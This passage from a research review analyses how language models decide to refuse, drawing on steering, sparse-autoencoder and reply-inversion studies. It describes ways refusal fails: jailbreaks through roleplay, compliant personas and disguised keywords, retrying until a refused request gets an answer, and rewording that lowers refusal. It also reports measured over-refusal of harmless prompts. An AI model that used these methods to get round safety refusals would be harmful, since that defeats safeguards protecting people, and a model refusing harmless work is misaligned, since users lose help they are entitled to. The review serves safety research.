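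Zhang and colleagues then extended the measurement to 71,583 English words. They appended each word to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse, and ranked the words by how far they moved the activation along the shared direction. Two separate halves of the prompts gave nearly the same ranking, with sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime at the top. To check the ranking against behaviour, the team appended 40 words from across the ranking to new prompts that the model refused about half the time. They grouped the words into eight bands by rank. Refusal rose with each band, from 17 points below the unaltered prompts in the lowest to 37 points above in the highest. In the other seven models, each with its own ranking, the gap between the top and bottom bands was 32 to 71 points, and refusal rose at five to seven of the seven steps between bands.

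The last test changed words that serve an ordinary purpose in a prompt. Small changes of wording lowered refusal of harmless prompts by 5 to 29 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for control changes, and refusal fell most where the activation had moved furthest. However, the stricter of two model judges rated only a third of the reworded prompts as still making the same request. Among those, refusal still fell by 5 to 19 points. On harmful prompts, similar changes lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points. Most of the lost refusals did not become harmful answers, since the share of responses that a classifier rated harmful rose by at most 4 points.

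### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues add evidence from refusals unrelated to harm. Their eleven categories include crime and hate speech, but also requests that lack necessary details, requests for things a text model can't do, and questions that treat the model as a person. The directions for these categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and some pairs were nearly orthogonal. The team steered along each direction and counted refusals on 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless.

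The table gives results for four of the directions in Gemma 2 9B. Each cell lists the percentage of harmful prompts the model refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts it refused.

| Category used to find the direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified professional advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Help with crimes | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
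| Treating the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

Over-refusal rises gradually for every direction, but it saturates by a strength of 60 for the safety directions and much later or not at all for the others. At low strengths the model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, but this advantage shrinks as the strength grows. Joad and colleagues describe the result as a single control knob that trades refusal against over-refusal, whichever direction they use. This fits the extremes, but their curves differ considerably between directions at moderate strengths. The results at low strengths are also uncertain. Joad and colleagues chose the test prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of each kind, which is hard to reconcile with over-refusal of only 20% to 29% at the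 weakest strength.

The reason the model gives for refusing does change with the direction. Gemma's refusals all cited the model's own limits when it was steered along the direction for treating the model as a person, and all cited safety or ethics when it was steered along the professional-advice direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports the same pattern for two broader types of refusal. Directions for missing knowledge and for safety both generally increased refusal, and each shifted the explanation towards its own subject.

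Joad and colleagues looked for shared features to explain how such different directions could have similar effects. For each category, they listed the 1,000 sparse autoencoder features whose activity best distinguished refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. In each of three layers of Gemma, between 878 and 893 features were on all eleven lists. I would be wary of that number on its own, because ten of the categories shared the same pool of harmless prompts and a list of 1,000 may include many features that don't matter. Steering provides better evidence for a shared core. In Gemma, adding the average direction of ten features from one category raised both refusal and over-refusal, while random sets of features had much weaker and less consistent effects.

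Removing directions had a different effect from adding them. Removing any one category's direction stopped at most 14% of Gemma's refusals across categories, but removing the best direction built from a mixture of categories stopped 81%. This makes sense if refusal depends on a weighted sum, because adding any direction that points partly towards refusal raises the sum, whereas removing one contribution leaves the others in place.

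Other experiments suggest that no single set of features makes up the whole score. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B 50 ordinary questions while setting 250 safety-related features to their average level on harmful prompts. The model refused only 8 of the questions, and the same change to random features caused no refusals. If those 250 features made up the whole score, most questions should have crossed the threshold.

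The steepness of a steering curve also depends on which vector researchers add. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), Tülu-3-8B refused 16% of XSTest's safe prompts without steering. One vector raised this to 50%, 98% and 100% at strengths of 2, 4 and 6, while another raised it to only 27%, 41% and 56% at the same strengths. The model and prompts were the same, so a gentle slope may simply mean that the vector points partly in an irrelevant direction.

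### A threshold with noise

The threshold and gradual accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem. Suppose the model refuses when its score $s$ plus some random noise exceeds $t$, and the noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - t}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. A tiny $\sigma$ gives a sharp switch, and a large one gives a gentle slope. With $t = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the formula gives these results:

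| Score | Chance of refusal | Chance of at least one answer in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 31% | over 99% |
| 1.3 | 93% | 42% |
| 1.6 | 99.9% | 1% |

A request with a score of 1.3 is well above the threshold, and the model would usually refuse it in a single test. But a user who tried eight times would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer. Partial activation is therefore a wider problem under this account than under a strict threshold, because the model sometimes answers requests somewhat above the threshold as well as those below it.

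Sampling a word from a model's probabilities is mathematically equivalent to adding independent random noise to every word's score and taking the highest. Ordinary sampling is therefore already a noisy threshold on $u_R - u_A$, though its noise has a slightly different shape from the noise assumed and a size proportional to the temperature. Larsen's results fit this fairly well. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests that got mixed responses across five attempts rose from 5% at a temperature of 0 to 13%, 17% and 24% at 0.3, 0.7 and 1. A temperature of 0 should produce no mixed responses, and Larsen attributes the 5% to small rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent labels from the judge.

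But noise can also mean features of a request that affect refusal and that the measured score leaves out. Each request would then have a fixed offset, and the model would treat it the same way every time. At a score of 1.3, the model would always refuse 93% of requests and always answer the other 7%, so trying eight times would gain nothing. The formula would describe the average refusal rate equally well in both cases, but the difference matters a lot for safety, because eight tries would get an answer to 7% of requests if the offsets are fixed and 42% if the noise varies with each try.

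The formula also accounts for the trade-off that Joad and colleagues found. For example, a harmful request might be at 0.9 and a harmless one at 0.5, again with $t = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$. Without steering, the model refuses the harmful request 31% of the time and the harmless one 1% of the time. A push of 0.3 raises these rates to 84% and 16%, which widens the gap from 30 to 68 percentage points. A push of 0.7 raises them to nearly 100% and 84%, which narrows the gap to 16 points. Steering moves both requests by the same amount, eventually past the threshold, so the distance between them doesn't change. For this reason, signal-detection studies such as *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) measure that distance separately from a model's overall willingness to refuse.

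Zhang and colleagues used a wider range of doses, which allows a rough numerical check. If each dose adds a fixed amount to the score, converting refusal rates back into values of $(s - t)/\sigma$ should give a straight line.

| Dose in Qwen3.5-4B | Refusal of OR-Bench's hard subset | Implied $(s - t)/\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 67.1% | 0.44 |
| −0.5 | 85.7% | 1.07 |
| 0 | 88.6% | 1.21 |
| +0.5 | 91.0% | 1.34 |
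| +1 | 93.9% | 1.55 |
| +1.5 | 94.8% | 1.63 |

The last column rises roughly linearly, by about 0.26 per unit of dose. The formula can also explain why the refusal rate for truly harmful prompts fell by only 4.1 points at a dose of −3, while the rate for the harmless set fell by 21.5. In units of $\sigma$, the two falls are much closer, at 0.60 and 0.76. The harmful prompts started further above the threshold, so a similar shift eliminated fewer refusals. Other S-shaped curves would probably fit about as well, and a serious limitation is that all of these figures are averages over hundreds of prompts.

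### Two traps in reading the curves

A model that always picks the likeliest word can make a smooth curve look like a step, as in the cookie example. In the two-opening formula, when $u_R$ exceeds $u_A$ by 0.5, the chance of refusal is 62% at a temperature of 1, 84% at 0.3 and 100% at 0. In *CBMAS* (2026), which steers models towards reassuring replies, the ranking of words flips at a certain dose, while the underlying difference in scores rises continuously.

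The most likely first word can also exaggerate how much refusal has changed. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used this setting to study factual questions that small models could not answer correctly. Shifting its activations made Qwen3-1.7B open every reply with a typical refusal phrase, but only about a third of the replies were refusals. In the rest, the model went on to give an answer.

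Averaging causes the opposite error, because it can turn a set of steps into a smooth curve. Suppose four prompts each have a perfectly sharp switch, at doses of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average refusal rate climbs from 0% through 25%, 50% and 75% to 100%, although no prompt ever has a refusal rate between 0% and 100%. With many prompts, the average at dose $\alpha$ is simply the share of prompts whose tipping point is at or below $\alpha$. If tipping points follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, that share is

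$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha - m}{\tau}\right)$$

which has exactly the same form as the noisy threshold. The averaged curves from both Zhang and colleagues and Joad and colleagues are therefore compatible with a sharp switch in every prompt, provided that prompts start at different distances from it. Mann and colleagues did find that the necessary push varied greatly between prompts.

Averages can't establish a threshold either. *RefusalBench* (2025) tested whether models decline questions when the accompanying source text is flawed, at low, medium and high levels of the flaw. Refusal rose by an average of 47 points from low to medium, which the paper says suggests a critical detection threshold. But the steep middle of an ordinary S-shaped curve would produce the same jump, and three levels are too few to tell the two apart. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*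 (2026) is more careful. It defines a threshold as the steering strength at which responses score 30 out of 100 on average, but also reports that most individual responses are either on topic or completely derailed, so few would score near 30.

### What would separate a switch from a slope

Measuring a separate refusal curve for each prompt would settle whether refusal switches on sharply or rises gradually. This would require steering each prompt at many closely spaced doses and sampling many replies at every dose. If there is a sharp switch, each curve should go from almost no refusals to almost all refusals within a narrow range of doses, even if that range differs between prompts. If refusal rises gradually, individual curves should be about as gentle as the average curve.

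Estimating a refusal rate precisely takes many samples. When the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 29 points with three samples, 16 with ten and 5 with a hundred. Research on perception has long used repeated trials at each level of a stimulus. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026), for example, simulates 100 trials at each of 19 levels and fits a curve with a threshold, a slope and an error rate at each end. The error rates matter for refusal too, because a curve may level off below 100%. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, refusal of unsafe requests by Qwen3-1.7B peaked at only 40% to 77%, depending on the dataset. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) has already measured such curves for an AI model's vision, by showing the model images at different contrasts, with ten repeats per condition,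 and fitting the share of positive answers.

Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for refusal. Zhang and colleagues came closest, drawing ten samples per prompt in eight models, but they used only two doses in each direction for most of the models and reported averages across prompts. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) drew only three samples per input. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) covered a wide range of doses but relied on a phrase search, which agreed with an independent judge on only half of the responses at the highest dose. Still, Zhang and colleagues built a test from prompts that each model refused about half the time. At least some of the randomness must therefore occur within prompts, which rules out a strict threshold under ordinary sampling.

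In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a step with a smooth curve for a different decision. They asked 44 open models whether using a given tool was wise in a described situation, such as running a humidifier in a dry room, and used a fixed rule to calculate how much the tool would help. A step predicted the models' answers to held-out questions as well as an S-shaped curve did. In the typical model, the rate of "yes" answers jumped as the evidence changed from negative to neutral, then stayed near one half however helpful the tool was. The probability of refusal might also jump, with considerable randomness on either side, which neither the strict threshold account nor the gradual account allows for.

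A test that needs less compute would skip sampling and read the probability of a refusal opening from the model at each dose. A switch would appear as a sudden change in the log-odds, and a gradual response as a nearly straight line. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* already uses a similar graded measure, but across layers rather than doses. Given Kazei's result, researchers would have to check how many refusal openings lead to real refusals. The test would also suit only models that reply immediately, because steering a model that writes out its reasoning first works largely by changing that reasoning, according to *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026).

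## The case that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps

The threshold and gradual accounts both hold that refusal depends on how strongly the model represents a request as harmful. A third account holds that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, so a model can recognise a request as plainly harmful and still answer it. If so, no threshold on the harm representation can fully explain refusal, and a model can give a dangerous answer even when that representation is strong.

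*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) illustrates how a model can recognise harm without refusing. In a small experiment, a medical model refused 14 overtly unsafe clinical requests and answered six, and its internal signals were translated into words. While the model was reading, signs of concern about safety appeared for both the refused and the answered requests. Refusal language appeared at that stage for only five of the 14 refused requests, but once the model began to respond, it appeared for all 14 and for none of the six answered requests. With so few cases, the experiment can't rule out that the concern was somewhat weaker for the answered requests.

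### Two places to read a request

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out the standard version of this account in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They studied chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. The models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the marker tokens that normally follow a request were left out, so refusal seemed to depend partly on processing at those tokens. To find out what changes there, the researchers compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last marker before the reply.

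At each position they formed two reference clusters, one of harmful instructions that the model refused and one of harmless instructions that it answered. They then looked at the model's mistakes, which were harmful instructions it answered and harmless ones it refused. All of these were plainly worded, with no jailbreak. One of their measures of where a mistake $x$ belongs was

$$\Delta(x) = \cos(x, C_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(x, C_{\text{harmless}})$$

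which is positive when the activation is more similar to the refused harmful cluster and negative when it is more similar to the answered harmless one.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues found that the models' mistakes grouped by content at the last token of the request. Harmful instructions that a model answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless ones that it refused were closer to the harmless cluster. At the last marker, the mistakes grouped by behaviour, so a harmful instruction that the model was about to answer looked like a harmless one. The team also checked neighbouring positions, but both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model only at the last token of the request.

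This is a problem for a strict threshold on harm. If answered harmful instructions have higher harm readings on average than refused harmless ones, then at least one answered request must have a higher reading than a refused one, which a strict threshold doesn't allow, wherever it is set. Random word choice can't explain the mistakes either, because the activations at the last marker already differ between refused and answered requests before the model picks its first word.

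Perceived harm could still affect refusal despite this result. An answered harmful request can be closer to the harmful cluster than to the harmless one and still have a lower reading than most refused requests. Mishra and colleagues found that refused harmful prompts tended to have higher readings at this position. The reading is also noisy because requests end in different words and punctuation marks, while the markers are always the same. This noise would make harm look less closely tied to refusal than it is.

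For jailbreak prompts, the refusal reading was low overall, but the harm reading stayed high for some kinds of attack. Zhao and colleagues used this to build Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a request by the harm cluster it falls in. On persuasion-based prompts that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. So Qwen2 had the information to recognise most of these requests as harmful, but answered them anyway. The harm reading also barely changed when the team retrained models to accept harmful instructions, which is good evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps.

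### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and a refusal direction from the last marker. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse, so ordinary steering could not show whether the directions had different meanings. The clusters could also have arisen if both positions encoded whether the request was harmful and that assessment changed by the last marker.

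The *reply-inversion test* separates the two by making recognition of harm and refusal lead to opposite words. It has four steps:

1. Take a request, such as one for help making a cake.
2. Append a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with instructions to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. Steer the model along the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction.
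4. See whether the reply changes.

"Certainly" is a typical opening for a helpful answer, but here it means that the request is harmful. "No" resembles a refusal, but here it means that the request is harmless. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
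| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction passes the test. Adding it to the cake request produced "Certainly", the reply for a harmful request. If the direction only made the model more inclined to refuse, adding it should have strengthened the "No".

The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues interpret the unchanged "No" for the cake as a sign that the model still judged the request harmless. But if the refusal direction simply makes the word "No" more likely, the model would say "No" however harmful it judged the request to be. The bomb request suggests this explanation is right, because adding the refusal direction made the model reply as if that request were harmless. The test therefore shows that the refusal direction doesn't work by raising perceived harm, but it doesn't show that perceived harm stays unchanged.

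A commenter on the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. One of the researchers replied that the direction seems to produce words that express refusal, a shallower effect than deciding to decline. The researcher expected mixed results if the question did not ask for a "No" or "Certainly", with some replies ignoring the question and refusing outright.

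In an independent test, Reblitz-Richardson added a harm direction and counted how often a model's judgment flipped. In Qwen2.5-14B, 33% of replies flipped. In Llama-3.1-8B, 23% flipped at first, but in a repeat that included a random direction of the same size for comparison, the harm direction flipped none and pushed replies towards "safe". The causal evidence from reply inversion has therefore held so far only in some models.

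### A two-step model

Write $h(x)$ for the harm reading of a request $x$, and $c$ for the context, such as the language, the instructions around the request or the persona the model has adopted. The model turns the harm reading into a refusal signal $r$ and refuses when that signal passes its own threshold $t_r$:

$$r = g(c)\,h(x) + b(c), \qquad \text{refuse when } r > t_r$$

The transfer strength $g$ is the share of the harm reading that reaches the refusal signal. The offset $b$ covers everything that raises or lowers the refusal signal independently of perceived harm, such as missing details, which cause some of the refusals in Joad and colleagues' categories.

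Suppose $t_r = 1$. The model refuses a request with a harm reading of 1.5 when $g = 1$ and $b = 0$. If the context halves $g$, the refusal signal drops to 0.75 and the model answers, although the harm reading is the same. The model also refuses a harmless request with a reading of 0.1 if $g = 1$ and something else in the context sets $b$ to 1.

When $g$ is positive, the rule is equivalent to refusing when

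$$h(x) > \frac{t_r - b(c)}{g(c)}$$

Within any one context, this is an ordinary threshold on harm. Mann and colleagues compared requests within a fixed jailbreak format, so they could have found threshold-like behaviour even if the two-step model is correct. The threshold changes between contexts. With $b = 0$, halving $g$ doubles the harm reading needed for a refusal, and if $g$ falls to zero, no harm reading is high enough to produce a refusal.

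The two models allow different failures:

| Failure | Threshold on harm alone | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a harmful request with a low harm reading | Possible | Possible |
| Answers a harmful request with a high harm reading | Impossible | Possible if transfer is weak |
| Refuses a harmless request with a high harm reading | Possible | Possible |
| Refuses a harmless request with a low harm reading | Impossible | Possible if something else raises $r$ |
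| Answers although $r$ is above its threshold | Not defined | Impossible |

The mistakes that Zhao and colleagues studied look like the second and fourth rows. The two-step model is easier to fit to them because it has more free parameters and rules out very little. Researchers need to find out what changes $g$ or $b$, preferably by changing one while the harm reading stays the same.

### Harm recognised across languages

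Models trained mostly on English often answer harmful requests in other languages that they would refuse in English. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* examined this gap in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and Indian languages. Sarvam-30B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialised sub-networks. The researchers translated pairs of malicious and harmless prompts into six languages and found a harm direction for each language.

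In the middle layers, the harm directions were nearly the same across languages. At layer 11 of 19, the English direction had an average cosine of 0.90 with the directions for the five Indian languages, which had an average cosine of 0.95 with each other. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was very different from the harm direction, and the cosine between them never exceeded 0.10. The length of this change grew steadily through the network, from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at the last layer.

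The right angle between the two directions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network can read a quantity along one direction and write its decision along another. A strict threshold on harm could therefore produce the same geometry. A more informative test is how well the harm reading separates refused prompts from answered ones. The average readings of the two groups differed most at layer 9, by 0.95 standard deviations. If the readings in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a refused prompt would have a higher reading than an answered one only about 75% of the time.

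An intervention at the last layer gives better support for a separate step. In that layer, attention made refusal less likely, while the expert sub-networks made it more likely. Halving the attention output restored refusal for 54% of the harmful prompts that the model had answered, and caused refusal on only one of 35 harmless prompts. Because the change came after the layers that detect harm, it can't have worked by strengthening that detection.

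Weaker detection and weaker transfer probably both contribute to the gap between languages, so the paper's conclusion that the gap is not a failure to detect harm is too strong. The average difference between harmful and harmless prompts was 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, or roughly 60% to 67% as large. By English standards, harmful prompts in Hindi or Tamil only partly activated the harm direction, and a fixed threshold would miss more of them for that reason alone. The earlier finding that a push along the harm direction restored many refusals also supports this explanation.

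Harm also seems to lead to refusal through the text that the model writes. When the researchers added the harm direction once, at layer 10, a reading at that layer showed that a refusal word had become about five times as likely, but the effect had vanished by the output. Refusals returned only when they added the direction for every generated token. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before answering, so this result may not apply to models that reply immediately. The researchers found a similar late opposition between components in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which does not reason first, but they did not compare single and repeated additions in that model.

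### Refusal blocked late in the network

The intervention in the multilingual experiment restored missing refusals. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, instead suppressed refusals that would normally occur. They used a difference-in-means direction to steer Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards a compliant persona. On 313 harmful requests, Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%.

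The steering began fairly late in the network, after the earlier layers had processed the request as usual. Any harm reading in those layers was therefore exactly the same with and without the persona, yet the model refused in one case and not in the other. A threshold on that reading can't explain the difference. This is strong evidence that something after the recognition of harm can prevent refusal. It doesn't show that this happens in ordinary use, because a persona set up in words would affect every layer.

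Zhong and Li then tried to bring refusals back in Llama:

- Adding the refusal direction two layers after the persona raised the refusal rate to 42.8%, and adding it at two late layers raised it to 65.5%.
- Removing the persona direction two layers after its addition raised the rate to 85.9%. Removing a random direction at the same layer left it at 1.6%.
- Adding the refusal direction well before the persona achieved almost nothing, with a rate of 2.6%.

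Zhong and Li conclude that the model computes a refusal signal and that the persona then stops it from being expressed. The late additions fit this conclusion, but the failure of the early one is hard to interpret. A safety classifier flagged 98% of the resulting replies as unsafe, whereas a judge looking for harmful information gave them an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3. Zhong and Li acknowledge that the combination may have disrupted the model in some other way. Their headline restoration, to 96.8%, is also less impressive than it sounds, because they removed the persona direction at the same layer where they added it, which mostly cancels the steering.

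The persona could also suppress refusal in a simpler way. Its direction had a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so a large push along it lowers the refusal signal directly. In the two-step model, this is a fall in $b$ rather than a weaker transfer. Whichever mechanism was responsible, suppressing refusal did not always produce a harmful answer. In Llama, judges classed 42.2% of the steered replies as harmful, while 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, and were typically incoherent or off-topic.

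*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) tested prompts written in ordinary language. It found that when roleplay framing led a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but weakened where the reply begins.

### What connects harm to refusal

If transfer is a real step, some part of the network must carry it out. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) identifies candidate attention heads (parallel units that move information between tokens) in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. One head in the intermediate layers starts the process, and later heads amplify a signal towards refusal. The first head adds little to the final output and cannot cause a refusal without the later computation. A weak response at any stage of this process would lower $g$.

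Training may also never connect recognition to refusal. According to *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a Yi model's activations distinguish politically sensitive content, but the model does not censor it at all, and its developers apparently never trained it to do so. The paper describes its division into detection, routing and output as a framework that other internal designs could also fit. Outside safety, *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* similarly finds that models from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters have a direction that separates answerable questions from impossible ones, such as mathematical expressions with no defined value, yet they often answer the impossible ones.

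Recognising harm and refusing seem to come from different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-3's activations before and after its training as an assistant. The representation of moral content formed during the initial training on text, and the later stages rotated it by about 40 degrees without rebuilding it. The refusal direction was almost entirely new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest precursor in the base model. Removing this direction eliminated OLMo-3's refusals but changed its accuracy on moral judgments by only about two points. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, removing the refusal direction lowered that accuracy from 75% to 60%, which suggests that the two steps are less separate in that model.

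The same safety training affects different base models slightly differently. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 75 base models with a billion parameters the same safety training, twice each. They then measured how often each resulting model failed to refuse about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. The failure patterns of two copies of the same base model had a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. For base models trained on the same data from different random starting points, the correlation was 0.811. The study doesn't show whether the difference lies in how the base models represent harm or in how refusal connects to that representation.

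### A threshold on the refusal signal

Supporters of the threshold account can accept most of this evidence if they move the threshold from the harm reading to the refusal signal $r$. The model would then refuse when $r$ is high enough, whatever the harm reading was. Arditi and colleagues' experiments with the refusal direction support this view. Zhong and Li's late additions are also consistent with it, since the additions brought back some refusals without changing the earlier harm reading.

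The reply keeps the threshold but gives up the original explanation, which was supposed to be that a model refuses because of something it recognises in the request. A threshold on $r$ mostly describes the last stage of a decision, and the closer to the output one measures $r$, the closer the claim comes to being circular. The reply also means that partial activation of a harmful concept is only one way to get a dangerous answer, because a request that fully activates the concept can still get one if the context weakens the transfer.

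Even in this form, the rule has to specify when the signal counts. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal score through the written reasoning of models that do poorly on safety tests. The score stayed about as high as in safer models for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that for some attacks that successfully jailbroke Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal readings instead both rose while the model was writing a harmful reply, apparently too late to stop it.

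If the threshold on $r$ applied only at the start of the reply, it would account for both findings. But Chua and colleagues also report one kind of attack in which the refusal reading was already high before the reply began, and the model answered anyway. This is the only failure in the table that the two-step model rules out, though a direction found by difference in means may be an imperfect measure of $r$. They also found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned around layer 12 of Llama and nearly at right angles by layer 27, so readings from the middle layers may not distinguish the two steps.

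The right fix depends on where the failure occurs. If the model did not recognise the harm, it needs more or better safety data. If it recognised the harm but did not refuse, the connection between recognition and refusal needs repair. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, makes this point and adds that developers cannot distinguish the two cases by refusal rates. Chua and colleagues tried the second kind of repair by training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B so that the harm and refusal directions become active together on harmful requests. The average success rate of attacks fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level, with no increase in over-refusal. However, the training also included examples of explicit refusals, so the stronger connection may not account for all of the improvement.

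## How specific harmful concepts combine into one refusal decision

The accounts so far mostly treat perceived harm as a single number. Models also represent specific dangers, such as weapons, fraud and hate, and on a fourth account refusal depends on how strongly each of these concepts is active. A request could weakly activate several concepts without strongly activating any. The model could refuse such a request under the sum rule, which adds the activations together, but not under the maximum rule, which uses only the strongest one.

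Some refusals fit neither rule in its simple form. Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach, or one for cleaning with ammonia, but it refuses to advertise cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Neither product is a harmful concept by itself. A score can allow for this with *interaction terms*, which count only when two features are active together:

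$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i(x) + \sum_{i<j} u_{ij}\, z_i(x)\, z_j(x)$$

As before, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The extra weight of features $i$ and $j$ together is $u_{ij}$. Suppose the threshold is 1, bleach and ammonia each have a weight of zero, and their interaction weight $u_{ij}$ is 1.2. With both features at a strength of 1, the score is 1.2 and the model refuses. With both at 0.5, the score is 0.3, because halving both strengths divides their product by four. A single harmful concept with a weight of 1.2 would still score 0.6 at half strength. Partial activation therefore lowers the score more, and makes refusal less likely, when the danger comes from a combination of concepts than when it comes from a single concept.

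### What a category adds to general harm

To find out what specific harms contribute, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, separated eleven categories of harm from the harm that they share. They studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each category they used 100 pairs of prompts with similar wording and different intent, such as coding a virus that deletes files and coding a tool that backs them up. The difference in means at the last token of the request gave a vector $v_c$ for each category $c$, and a set of pairs drawn from all the categories gave a general harm vector $v_g$, with direction $\hat{v}_g$. They then removed the general part from each category's vector:

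$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

The remainder, $\tilde{v}_c$, is the *category residual*. In the earlier two-number example, the harmfulness direction was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the vector for fraud is (5, 2). Its projection onto the harmfulness direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6, so the general part is 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.76, 3.68) and the residual is (2.24, −1.68). The residual's projection onto the harmfulness direction is zero, so adding it to an activation leaves the harm reading at that layer unchanged. If refusal depended only on that reading, adding the residual would not affect refusal.

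In practice, the residuals often affect whether a model judges a request harmful. Park and colleagues added each residual to harmless instructions and ran a version of Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test, in which the model replies "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The residuals for hate and adult content produced the most new "Certainly" replies in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects, and the other five, including fraud and malware, had little or none. The models largely agreed on this order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. Part of what makes hate harmful therefore lies outside the general direction, while what makes fraud harmful seems to lie mostly along it, with the rest of fraud's vector representing the subject.

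More harmful judgments did not always bring more refusals. In Qwen, the hate residual raised harmful judgments by 60.6 percentage points across 99 prompts but caused refusals on only 1.0% of them. The illegal-activity residual raised harmful judgments by 5.1 points and caused refusals on 7.1%. A phrase search counted the refusals, and the two residuals differ by only one refusal versus seven. This difference is weaker evidence than the hate result alone, in which about 60 judgments changed but only one refusal occurred.

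That case is something of an exception, because the residuals that raised harmful judgments most also tended to cause the most refusals, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 within each model. Still, it means researchers can't infer a concept's weight in the refusal score from how harmful the model judges it to be, as one would expect if recognising harm and refusing are separate steps.

The formula separates category-specific residuals from general harm, but later layers partly reconnect them. Park and colleagues added a residual at a single layer and measured how closely the activations in later layers aligned with general harm. Most residuals increased this alignment more than random directions did, typically with the largest effect when added in the middle or later layers. The network apparently converts some category-specific signal into general harm, so a low harm reading in one layer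 doesn't rule out a high reading in a later one. However, the largest added residual was 60% as long as the activation itself, and smaller ones had smaller effects, so a faint natural signal might contribute very little. The experiments also added only one category at a time.

### From specific features to refusal features

Sparse autoencoders and related tools break the same process into smaller parts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for particular dangers, such as software backdoors, feed into more general features that respond to many kinds of harmful request, which in turn feed into features that promote refusal. The specific features respond mostly to ordinary text, while the general ones respond to users' requests to an assistant. A plausible explanation is that the model learns about separate kinds of harm during pretraining and learns to connect them during its later training as an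 assistant.

Weak signals of harm can add up under this arrangement, but their total may still fall short of the level needed for refusal. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer a weapons request that disguised its key word. After the model had written the word itself, the two features most likely to represent harmful requests were active at only about 30% and 10% of the strength they reached for the plainly worded request. The model gave some information before it refused. The features were therefore partly active without an immediate refusal, but one example isn't enough to determine which rule the model follows.

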